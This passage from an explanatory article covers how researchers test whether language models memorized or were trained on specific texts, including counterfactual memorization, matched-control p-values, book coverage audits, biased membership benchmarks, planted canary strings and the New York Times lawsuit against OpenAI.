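Recitation made up most of the memorized text at every model size. The share of recollection grew from 4.5% in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.3% in the 12-billion one, which suggests that larger models memorize more rare text. But recollection includes everything the sorting rules don't place in another category, and those rules recognize only two kinds of pattern. Prashanth and colleagues found that much of the recollected prose was legal or religious, and they suspect that it differs from common versions only in its translation or numbering. The share of rare text is therefore probably smaller than the recollection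 figures suggest, as Huang, Yang and Potts found when they examined apparently rare sequences in Pythia.

### What one copy adds

An auditor who wants to know about a particular document needs to separate its contribution from that of all the other copies. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined a measure that does this:

counterfactual memorization of x = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

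Accuracy is the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly when given the real text before each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models trained on an obscure contact page predict 90% of its tokens and other models predict 30%. The page scores 0.60, the difference between the two. If models trained on a textbook's reprint of the twenty-third psalm predict 98% of its tokens and other models predict 97%, the reprint scores 0.01, because every model can recite the psalm, including those not trained on the reprint.

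Training a new pair of models for each document would take too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of a collection of about two million documents. Roughly 100 of the models had trained on any given document and 300 had not, so they could score every document with the same 400 models. They did this for news, general web pages and Wikipedia.

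Common text scores low because each model is trained on a random quarter of the collection. If a text has ten other copies, the chance that a given model was trained on none of them is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. So about 94% of the models trained without the document were still trained on another copy of it, and with a hundred other copies, practically all of them were.

The news documents with the highest memorization scores included a report printed entirely in capital letters (0.65) and a soup recipe (0.58). Two notices about stock options that followed the same template scored 0.04. Among the roughly 38,000 news documents with at least one near-duplicate, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39). Studies that measure recitation, by contrast, find that memorization increases with the number of copies.

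The collection contained a Reuters article twice, with identical text and web addresses that differed only in whether they began with "http" or "https". One copy was available for training and the other was held out. Training on the first copy raised accuracy by 0.378 on both copies, so the increase could not show which one the model had been trained on.

A low score can also mean that the text was too hard to learn. Poorly formatted pages and foreign-language passages often scored low because even the models trained on them predicted them badly. A tester has to look at the accuracies as well as their difference to tell the two cases apart.

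These models went through their data 60 times, so they memorized far more than a model that sees each page once or a few times. Nobody outside a company can train 400 versions of its model. The test by Tiwari and colleagues is an imperfect substitute that takes less computation. The definition is still useful because it covers what one particular copy added, which is what the textbook publisher wants to know.

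### Scoring a text against others the model has not seen

Auditors usually have one finished model and cannot retrain it. Cooper and colleagues suggest running the same audit on texts the model cannot have seen, choosing them to match the tested text in source, format and length, and using their scores as the standard. From these controls they compute a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of controls)

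Suppose an auditor tests one paragraph from a news site against 99 control paragraphs that the site published after the model's training ended. Two of the controls score at least as high as the tested paragraph, which puts it in the top three of 100, so p = 3 ÷ 100 = 0.03. If the paragraph had not been in the training data and had been picked in the same way as the controls, it would have had a 3% chance of ranking that high.

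The 0.03 is not the probability that the developer never used the paragraph, because that probability also depends on how likely this was before the test. An auditor who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 controls. That rate applies to each text separately, so an auditor who tests 5,000 texts the model was not trained on should expect about five false accusations. Keeping the chance of any false accusation to 5% would take about 100,000 controls under the simplest correction for multiple tests.

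The test does not require a rule against prompts that leak the answer, because the leak raises the controls' scores too. The effect of stock phrasing also cancels out, but only if the controls share that phrasing. The right controls for a privacy notice are new privacy notices. If the notice were compared with paragraphs from new novels, it would get a very low p-value whether or not the developer had trained on it.

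To find out how much reproduction is due to predictable text rather than memorization, Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages dated 2021 to 2023, which were in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. They gave the model a 50-token prefix from each passage and used greedy decoding.

| Length of target | Members reproduced | Non-members reproduced | Non-member rate as a share of the member rate |
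|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

At 10 tokens, predictability alone could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction, but at 50 tokens it accounts for very little. The non-member rates include the extra 1 from the p-value formula, so the 0.04% represents a single reproduced control. That control contained text from before the cut-off, which makes it a mislabeled member.

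The ten-token figure may still be too low because members and controls come from different years, the same flaw that inflated scores on the WikiMIA benchmark. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that if controls score lower than matched non-members would, the real false-positive rate is higher than stated.

Longer targets look better than shorter ones when they are scored by probability instead of by whether the model reproduces them. To hold false positives to about 0.1%, a 10-token target needed a probability above 0.95, because the model gave so many unseen endings a probability near 1. A 50-token target needed only 8.9 × 10⁻⁶. After subtracting the false-positive rate, 1.06% of the short targets and 2.64% of the long ones counted as memorized, although the model reproduced the short ones ten times as often.

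This test misses members when the controls contain old text. Cooper and colleagues found 12 contaminated passages among their 5,000 controls, including the two highest-scoring ones. At the strictest setting, where the highest-scoring control sets the threshold, removing the 12 raised the share of members counted as memorized from 0.44% to 3.06%.

### Four books and their controls

A dispute about a novel concerns one work, so there is no population of texts to sample from. Cooper and colleagues therefore used a census, scoring every passage in the book. They moved a 100-token window through the text, with the first 50 tokens as the prefix and the last 50 as the target, so that many overlapping targets covered each character. They did the same with a book the author published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. They set the threshold at the highest score in this later book, rounded up to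 the next power of ten. Coverage is the share of the older book's characters that lie in at least one target scoring above the threshold.

All four older books are in Books3, the collection of copyrighted books on which Meta trained Llama. The results are for the 70B model.

| Book in the training data | Control by the same author | Threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* (Dan Brown) | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
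| *The Hunger Games* (Suzanne Collins) | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* (Ta-Nehisi Coates) | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* (Joseph Finder) | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | effectively none |

The thresholds are very small because each applies to the product of 50 token probabilities. A probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.6, and 10⁻²⁷ to about 3.5. Few passages of new prose are that predictable. When Cooper and colleagues raised each threshold 100,000-fold, coverage was still 55.6% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4% for *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% for the Coates book.

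Only one window from *Killer Instinct* passed. The book was in the training data, yet its scores were indistinguishable from those of a novel that was not. An author who ran this audit on an equally obscure book and found nothing would learn very little about whether the developer trained on it.

The census has no false-positive rate. Neighbouring windows share most of their text, so they are not independent draws, and the threshold is the highest score that any window in one control book reached. A single window of famous text can therefore raise the threshold sharply. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and a model trained on many copies of the poem will give its lines a high probability. If one of those windows had set the threshold, it could have been close to 1 instead of 10⁻²⁷, and almost nothing in *The Hunger Games* would have passed. Cooper and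 colleagues therefore looked through the highest-scoring windows of each control book and removed the passages that they could trace to earlier sources, including quotations from *The Hunger Games* itself. They used an AI model, Claude, to search the web for sources, and a person checked every removal. They kept passages that were merely predictable, because the control is meant to measure predictability.

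The coverage measurement includes quotations from the older books because it was meant to cover each whole work, so it can count passages that the model learned somewhere else. The Coates book is an extreme example, since its main essays first appeared in *The Atlantic*. The 31.3% is good evidence that Llama memorized much of the writing, but a model trained on the magazine's website and not on the book might score about as well.

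Some works have no matched control. Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in every large training corpus, and there will be no new ones by him to use as controls. Cooper and colleagues say that an auditor can fall back on a looser comparison, such as new mysteries by other writers, if the report states plainly what the controls were. But new mysteries lack Doyle's Victorian prose as well as his fame, so they provide a weaker test of whether a model was trained on his stories. A line from *Hamlet* is even harder to match, because a good control would have to be equally famous and absent from the training data, and a text that famous is already all over the web.

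Cooper and colleagues also distinguish what a model has memorized from what a user could extract from it. If a passage has probability p, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3 ÷ p attempts. If p is 10⁻²¹, that is 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand per second. With 100,000 attempts per passage, a user could expect to recover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, although 68.5% of the book counts as memorized. Cooper and colleagues propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for passages that pass the threshold and that a user could produce within a realistic number of tries.

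### Completing text after its removal

All of this assumes that a model that recites a long passage must have trained on it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then gave it the first 25 tokens of every document and found 151,598 cases in which it wrote the next 25 exactly. They deleted those 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

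| What they deleted | Training data left | Sequences the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the 50 tokens | 99.95% | about 40% |
| Any stretch sharing a run of 5 tokens with a memorized sequence | 69% | about 1% |

The passages that survived the light deletion were mostly template text, such as pages on the history of a surname, citations of online study guides and calendars of the moon's phases, along with famous quotations. After the heavy deletion, a larger share were patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for near-copies of a random sample of the surviving passages and found some for every one.

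Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment while retraining OLMo 2 1B on 210 billion tokens. Their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences without having seen them verbatim. Their corpus was about six times as large, so more near-copies may have remained in it, though the set-ups also differ in other ways.

Liu and colleagues then produced the effect deliberately. They chose texts of about 250 tokens that were too recent for the models to have seen, including a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In some copies they replaced tokens at regular intervals with random ones, and in others they randomly changed the case of letters. After fine-tuning on copies with half the tokens replaced, even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce a target text. No damaged copy shared a long enough run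 of tokens with the original for an n-gram search to find it. The result is consistent with estimates by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, which imply that a thousand such copies would cause as much memorization as well over a hundred intact ones.

Liu and colleagues conclude that no choice of n gives a satisfactory definition of membership, and that developers should report more than n-gram overlap when they check for contamination. They add that deleting a text and retraining may not stop a model from producing it.

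Cooper and colleagues reply that the deletion experiment does not weaken extraction as evidence. Near-duplicates of the deleted passages remained in the data, and under their definition a text is a member if the data contains anything within a small edit distance of it. They argue that a model that completes a deleted passage from its near-duplicates has memorized the passage. They also object that the experiment had no matched controls, so it does not show what a calibrated audit would have found.

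The two groups largely agree about what happened. Liu and colleagues attribute the surviving completions to near-duplicates and predictable patterns. They claim that a completion may be insufficient evidence for membership defined by n-grams, not that it is no evidence of memorization, which is the broader claim their critics answer. The groups disagree over whether "in the training data" should mean either that a document contained these words or nearly these words, or that the developer used a particular file. The deletion experiment doesn't undermine extraction as evidence of the first. A completion was never enough to establish the second, and the 40% survival rate after removal is a good measure of how far short it can fall for template text.

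The reply works less well for the damaged copies. When Cooper and colleagues allow for near-copies in their book census, they accept up to five different tokens in 50. A copy with half its tokens replaced is far outside that limit, so the original would count as a non-member even though the model had learned it from the copies. A calibrated audit could correctly detect the memorization while a search of the data under either definition found nothing. Liu and colleagues could not produce this outcome with natural data, so an auditor has little reason to expect it by accident, but a developer could arrange it to hide a text.

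## From a test result to a claim about what was in the training data

A model that completes the Gettysburg Address learned the speech from somewhere, but not necessarily from a particular history book. A textbook publisher that accuses a developer of training on its book needs other evidence, even if the model recites the speech perfectly.

### Four claims about one page

Suppose the history book reprints the speech beside two paragraphs of the publisher's own commentary, and the publisher tests a model on that page. The publisher could make any of four claims, each harder to support than the one before.

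| Claim | What would make it true | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned these words somewhere | Quotations, excerpts or damaged copies in the training data | A low loss or a long exact completion, compared with controls |
| Some copy was in the training data | At least one document with the whole text, or nearly all of it | Long exact completions from many parts of the text, or a search of the data |
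| This document was in the training data | The publisher's own book | A test on wording that occurs only in that book, or a search of the data |
| The document came from a named source | A download from, say, the publisher's website | The developer's records, or a marker that only that website's copy contains |

Testing the commentary is more useful than testing the speech, which can support only the first two claims. If the model recites a long stretch of commentary that exists nowhere else, the book, or at least an excerpt from it, was in the training data. The publisher still would not know where the developer got the text, which could have come from a page a student posted or a scan in a pirate library.

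For an obscure text, the four claims are nearly equivalent. A random 36-character identifier that GPT-2 recited appeared in only one training document, so the recitation could be traced to that document. Each extra copy of a text gives the model another way to have learned the words without training on the document in dispute.

A model's ability to summarize a book well supports none of the four claims. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) mention authors who sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarize their books, but a model could learn to do that from the books' Wikipedia pages.

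### Why a test may never amount to proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that no membership test on a commercial model can prove that the developer used a particular document.

A writer who offers a test result as proof must first show that the test has a low false-positive rate.

The false-positive rate has to apply to the writer's own text and to models trained without it. Suppose the developer has collected her text and flips a coin, training on everything if it lands heads and on everything except her text if it lands tails. The false-positive rate is the share of training runs after tails in which the test would still indicate that the model was trained on her text.

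Nobody outside the company can do those runs. The training data and procedure are secret, and even someone who knew both would have to pay to train new large models.

Every substitute for training models without the writer's text measures something else. The most common one is to run the test on texts published after the model's training ended and count how many it flags. Those texts differ from hers in topic and style. They also can't reveal a model that happens to behave oddly on her text alone. Suppose that half of all models trained without her text would have a loss of 0 on it and the other half a loss of 1, while every model has a loss of 1 on every later text. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would never flag a later text, so its false-positive rate would appear to be zero, but its rate on her text would be 50%.

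Researchers can reduce differences in topic and style by using only texts from just before and just after the training cut-off. This limits the test to texts from a short period, and the developer may have stopped collecting from the writer's website a year earlier. In that case, none of her texts from just before the cut-off would be in the training data, even if the developer had used her older work.

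The third substitute is to compare the published text with versions that the author never released. Zhang and colleagues describe an ideal case, in which J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could just as easily have written about Leo Osborne. A model trained on the web without the Harry Potter books would still give "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because publication led fans, reviewers and Wikipedia editors to write about Harry Potter elsewhere in the training data.

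This problem is worst for famous text, because other people have repeated the published words so often. The coin flip has the same problem. If the coin lands tails and the developer removes one edition of the twenty-third psalm, thousands of other copies remain, so even someone who could do all the training runs would learn almost nothing about that edition.

### How controls chosen afterwards inflated published scores

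Badly chosen controls can badly distort published success rates. Developers rarely release data they held out of training, so researchers often assemble members and non-members after a model's release, taking members from sources the developer probably used and non-members from newer pages.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), reviewed this practice and found at least ten new tests that had been evaluated on such sets. To check the sets, they trained a simple classifier to separate members from non-members using only word counts. The classifier did not use a language model, so it could not detect memorization, and on a fair set its AUC should have been about 0.5. It scored 0.99 on WikiMIA, the benchmark of old and new Wikipedia pages, and at least 0.6 on nearly all the others. On WikiMIA the most useful words were years, such as 2014 and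 2023.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) ran similar checks on eight sets, one of them for image models. They compared the best published test on each set with classifiers they called blind because the classifiers never query the model. The table shows six of the results.

| Evaluation set | Measure | Best test that used the model | Blind classifier |
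|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | Members caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
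| arXiv excerpts, before and after the Pile's cut-off | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |

Das and colleagues beat the published tests on WikiMIA without using a classifier. Their program found the latest date in each excerpt and labeled the excerpt a member if that date was before 2023. It correctly identified 52.3% of the members.

The Gutenberg set shows how hard it is to repair such a comparison. Its creators used only books first published between 1850 and 1910 so that members and non-members would be equally old. But Project Gutenberg added the members to its online library before February 2019 and the non-members afterward, and it changed its standard preface in between. One clue to a book's membership was whether a web link ended in ".htm" or ".html". When Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of each book to remove such text, their word counter still had an AUC of 0.89. Volunteers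 may also have digitized the better-known books first, which would make the members more famous than the non-members, but neither study measured this.

The tests may still detect some memorization, since a test could use both the model's memory and the date, but these results mean we cannot tell from the published scores how much comes from each. On randomly divided data, the tests do little better than chance. Meeus and colleagues ran 11 tests on Pythia-6.9B with members and non-members from the Pile's own random split, and the highest AUC on any of six kinds of text was 0.539.

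Even a random split can become biased if researchers filter it afterwards. The loss test reached an AUC of about 0.78 on arXiv and medical papers after Duan and colleagues removed the non-members that overlapped most with the training data. On the same filtered sets, Meeus and colleagues' word counter scored 0.730 and 0.783 without using any language model. Most of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the filter, which left unusual documents as the non-members.

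### What BookMIA rewards

BookMIA matters most for famous text because researchers have used it to support claims about copyrighted books. Shi and colleagues used this set of 50 memorized and 50 new books, with 100 excerpts of 512 words from each, to set their threshold for GPT-3.

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) had identified the memorized books by asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 to fill in a blanked-out character name in short passages from 571 works of fiction. The passages contained no other names. Always guessing "Mary" would have been right 0.6% of the time, and one of the researchers, working from the passages alone, got none right. GPT-4 got 98% right for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% for the first Harry Potter book, but about 2% to 3% for typical Pulitzer nominees and bestsellers.

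Chang and colleagues then searched the web for ten-word sequences from each book. The number of Google results had a rank correlation with GPT-4's accuracy of 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later books. Sequences from the Harry Potter book returned 3,074 results on average, and those from *The Hunger Games* 92. Many of the copyrighted excerpts were on review sites, study guides and flashcard sites. Chang and colleagues suggest that popularity explains both the web copies and the memorization, and say that nobody outside OpenAI can determine whether the books themselves were in the training data.

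BookMIA's members are therefore mostly famous books, and a test can score well by recognizing fame, age or file format. Meeus and colleagues' word counter reached an AUC of 0.94, and its most useful clues included "didn", "wasn" and "hadn", fragments of contractions that were formatted differently in the two groups' files. Das and colleagues trained their classifier on some authors and tested it on others so that it couldn't rely on characters' names, and it still reached an AUC of 0.80.

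BookMIA has no older books that the developer left out of the training data, and no obscure books that the developer used, like *Killer Instinct*. A high score on it is therefore weak evidence of how well a test would do on either kind.

### What matched controls can and cannot answer

Better controls answer part of Zhang and colleagues' argument. The matched comparisons that Cooper and colleagues ran on books and Wikipedia passages rank a text among similar unseen texts using the one model available, without estimating how other models would behave.

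Zhang and colleagues accept that a ranking can give a valid false-positive rate, on two conditions. The tested text must have been chosen at random from the same pool as the controls, and that choice must not have affected the rest of the training data. A model that wasn't trained on the tested text is then no more likely to behave oddly on it than on any control. They object that a published article was not chosen at random from a pool.

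The disagreement is therefore about how closely real texts can meet those conditions. A paragraph drawn at random from a news site comes fairly close if the controls are paragraphs that the same site published a few weeks later. Meeus and colleagues tried this with arXiv papers and OpenLLaMA, a model with public training data that ends in February 2023. Word counts barely distinguished the February papers from the March papers (AUC 0.534). Das and colleagues found that March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4" or a formatting command for a computer vision conference, but such clues helped their blind classifier little. It identified only 2.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The membership tests also did little better than chance on these papers, so a fair comparison may not show whether a text was in the training data.

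None of this fixes a test on famous text, because there is no pool of unseen psalms from which the one in the book could have been chosen at random. The result then depends largely on the choice of controls. Nik Khah's famous lines, for example, scored 0.83 against one set of controls and 0.94 against another.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the method's false-positive rate, when measured on open models whose training documents are known, applies to those models and texts and may not carry over to ChatGPT.

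Outsiders are more likely to get the evidence they need in a lawsuit, because a court can order a company to hand over records or let the other side inspect the training data. An inspection can show that a document was in the data without anyone having to estimate a false-positive rate.

### Strings planted before training

An owner who plans ahead can create the random choice that published text lacks. Zhang and colleagues' example is a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The site could hide the number in the page's code, where readers do not see it but a program that collects web pages does. The auditor later computes the model's loss on the real number and on other numbers that the site could have drawn, and ranks them:

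false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ N

The auditor chooses a number at random from N candidates and accuses the developer only if that number is among the k with the lowest loss. With 1,000 candidates and k = 1, the false accusation rate is at most 0.1%, whatever the model and however the developer trained it. This works because the number is random and people are unlikely to quote it. The BIG-bench canary string no longer meets the second condition, because people have reproduced it in blog posts and other benchmarks.

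A test with a low false-positive rate may still find nothing. Meeus and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers inserted copyright traps, which are unusual made-up passages, into the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. The controls were passages generated in the same way but never inserted.

| Score | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
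|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.509 | 0.538 | 0.592 |
| Min-K% | 0.509 | 0.547 | 0.626 |
| Ratio to a reference model (Llama 2) | 0.542 | 0.617 | 0.704 |
| Word counter, no model | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.543 |

The figures are AUCs, so even with 1,000 copies, the best score would rank a control above a real trap three times in ten. An owner would need many traps, or a larger model that memorizes more.

Traps cannot show whether a model trained on the existing copies of an old, famous text. The copies of the psalm already on the web contain no trap, and adding one now would not reveal what earlier models trained on. A publisher could plant a string in a new edition, and if a future model ranked that string first, this would be good evidence that the developer had used the edition. The psalm's fame would not matter because the test would use only the string. However, the developer's cleaning programs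 might remove the string before training.

Watermarking has a similar limit. The owner uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and slightly favours the green ones in the text. A model trained on enough of this text tends to favour them too, and Zhang and colleagues report that researchers can detect this when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. But the owner must be free to choose the words, so the method can't be used on a text whose wording is fixed, such as the Gettysburg Address.

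Zhang and colleagues also accept long verbatim extraction as proof. They roughly estimate its false-positive rate as the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. For half a page of ordinary news, the second number is so large that a chance match is practically impossible. But the estimate assumes that the continuations are about equally likely for a model that has not trained on the text. If a model is accused of training on one edition of a famous speech, it may have trained on all the other editions, and it will then give nearly all its probability to one continuation even if it never saw the edition in question. Extraction can show that the model learned the speech, but the estimate does not apply to the claim that it trained on that edition.

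### Testing many documents at once

Combining a weak test's results over many documents can also strengthen it. Maini and colleagues (2024) do this with a method they call dataset inference. It tests whether a developer used a collection, such as a newspaper's archive, by comparing scores on the published documents with scores on similar documents the owner never released.

Combining documents can help a lot. If the scores are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, the gap between members and non-members, relative to the noise, grows with the square root of the number of documents. An AUC of 0.54 for one document would become about 0.84 for the average of 100 documents and 0.999 for 1,000. Combining real scores helps less. Meeus and colleagues combined the scores of all the excerpts in each arXiv paper and still did barely better than chance at telling whether the paper was in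 the Pile's training split.

Averaging also magnifies any bias in the controls. Suppose the publisher of an anthology of 500 famous poems compares them with 500 unpublished poems by the same editors. The famous poems will have much lower losses because other copies are all over the web. In a single pair, the unpublished poem might occasionally have the lower loss, but a test on all 500 pairs will almost certainly identify the anthology as training data, whether or not the developer used it. Banaei and colleagues' test made this kind of error on its collections of unseen scientific papers.

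Pooling works best for a large collection of texts that few people have copied, with controls that differ from those texts only by chance. An owner can create such controls by withholding a random share of the collection from publication. A single famous text can't be tested this way, because it is only one text and is already published.

### From a likelihood ratio to a probability

A test that falls short of proof can still be useful evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of its contribution:

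odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose a judge, before any test, puts the odds that a developer trained on a particular newspaper's page at 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%). In the syndicated-news experiment by Liu and colleagues, a positive result had a likelihood ratio of about 62 when the training data contained no other version of the story. Such a result would raise the odds to about 62 to 4, or a probability of about 94%. When the training data did contain other versions, the ratio was 1, so a positive result would leave the probability at 20%.

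A judge usually does not know which situation applies. The table covers the cases in between, assuming that the test detects nearly every text that was in the training data and that other versions are equally likely to be in the data whether or not the newspaper's page was.

| Chance that other versions were in the training data | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the developer used this page |
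|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62 | 94% |
| 10% | 8.7 | 69% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 33% |
| 100% | 1 | 20% |

A 10% chance that the training data contained other versions of a text is enough to make a near-certain result doubtful. For a famous speech or psalm, that chance is practically 100%, so the test gives no reason to change one's opinion about whether any particular edition was in the data.

The 62 also comes from fine-tuned models, and a test on a text from ordinary pretraining is usually much weaker.

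### The New York Times and the copies on other sites

An ongoing lawsuit involves the difference between training on some copy of a text and training on the publisher's own copy. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and presented examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI replied publicly in January 2024 that the recited passages appeared to come from years-old articles that had spread to several third-party websites. It also accused the newspaper of manipulating its prompts, often by including long excerpts from the articles. Press Gazette quotes the company as saying that memorization is more common when pieces of a text appear on many public websites.

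That explanation agrees with the research on copy counts, and the complaint about prompts is fair if the excerpts gave the answer away. But the explanation also implies that the training data contained copies of the Times's articles, even if they came from other websites. Ian Crosby, the newspaper's lead lawyer, likewise said in a statement in Silicon Republic's *NYT AI lawsuit is ‘without merit’, says OpenAI* that the company had conceded using the Times's work to build ChatGPT.

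The source of the copy may matter more for another of the plaintiffs' claims. In October 2026 the newspapers argued that OpenAI had designed its software to remove copyright information, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). A third-party copy might have lost its byline and copyright notice before OpenAI collected it. A model's ability to recite an article doesn't show which copy it learned from, so that dispute depends on OpenAI's records.

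Both sides have since moved on from a handful of examples. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let major parts of the case proceed, as reported in IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). In September 2026 all three parties asked for a ruling before trial, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the company's account of the evidence:

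- OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction.
- The longest matches that any expert identified were 29 and 43 words. Researchers usually want at least 37 words before they call a match memorized.
- Experts for three groups of plaintiffs used more than 250 million prompts to force reproduction. They obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each.

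These are one party's figures, and the plaintiffs dispute the conversation sample. In July 2026, The New York Times (2026) asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, arguing that the company had violated court orders and failed to preserve chat records.

The figures measure how often ChatGPT reproduces articles, which is relevant to whether it harms the newspapers' business. Even if accurate, they are weak evidence about what OpenAI trained on, because a model can train on a document and never recite it. The forced matches could show that some copies were in the training data, but the strength of that evidence depends on the length of the matches and on how often the same prompts produced matches for articles published after training. OpenAI's brief is more direct evidence than any of these tests. In it, the company says that it trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl,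 a public archive of billions of web pages, and on datasets it built from other websites, and that both included news articles.

The main question before the judge is therefore whether the training was fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. The publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). On 6 November 2026, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. The judge had not yet ruled when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported this five days later. A ruling on fair use could settle much of the case without anyone establishing which website the recited articles came from.
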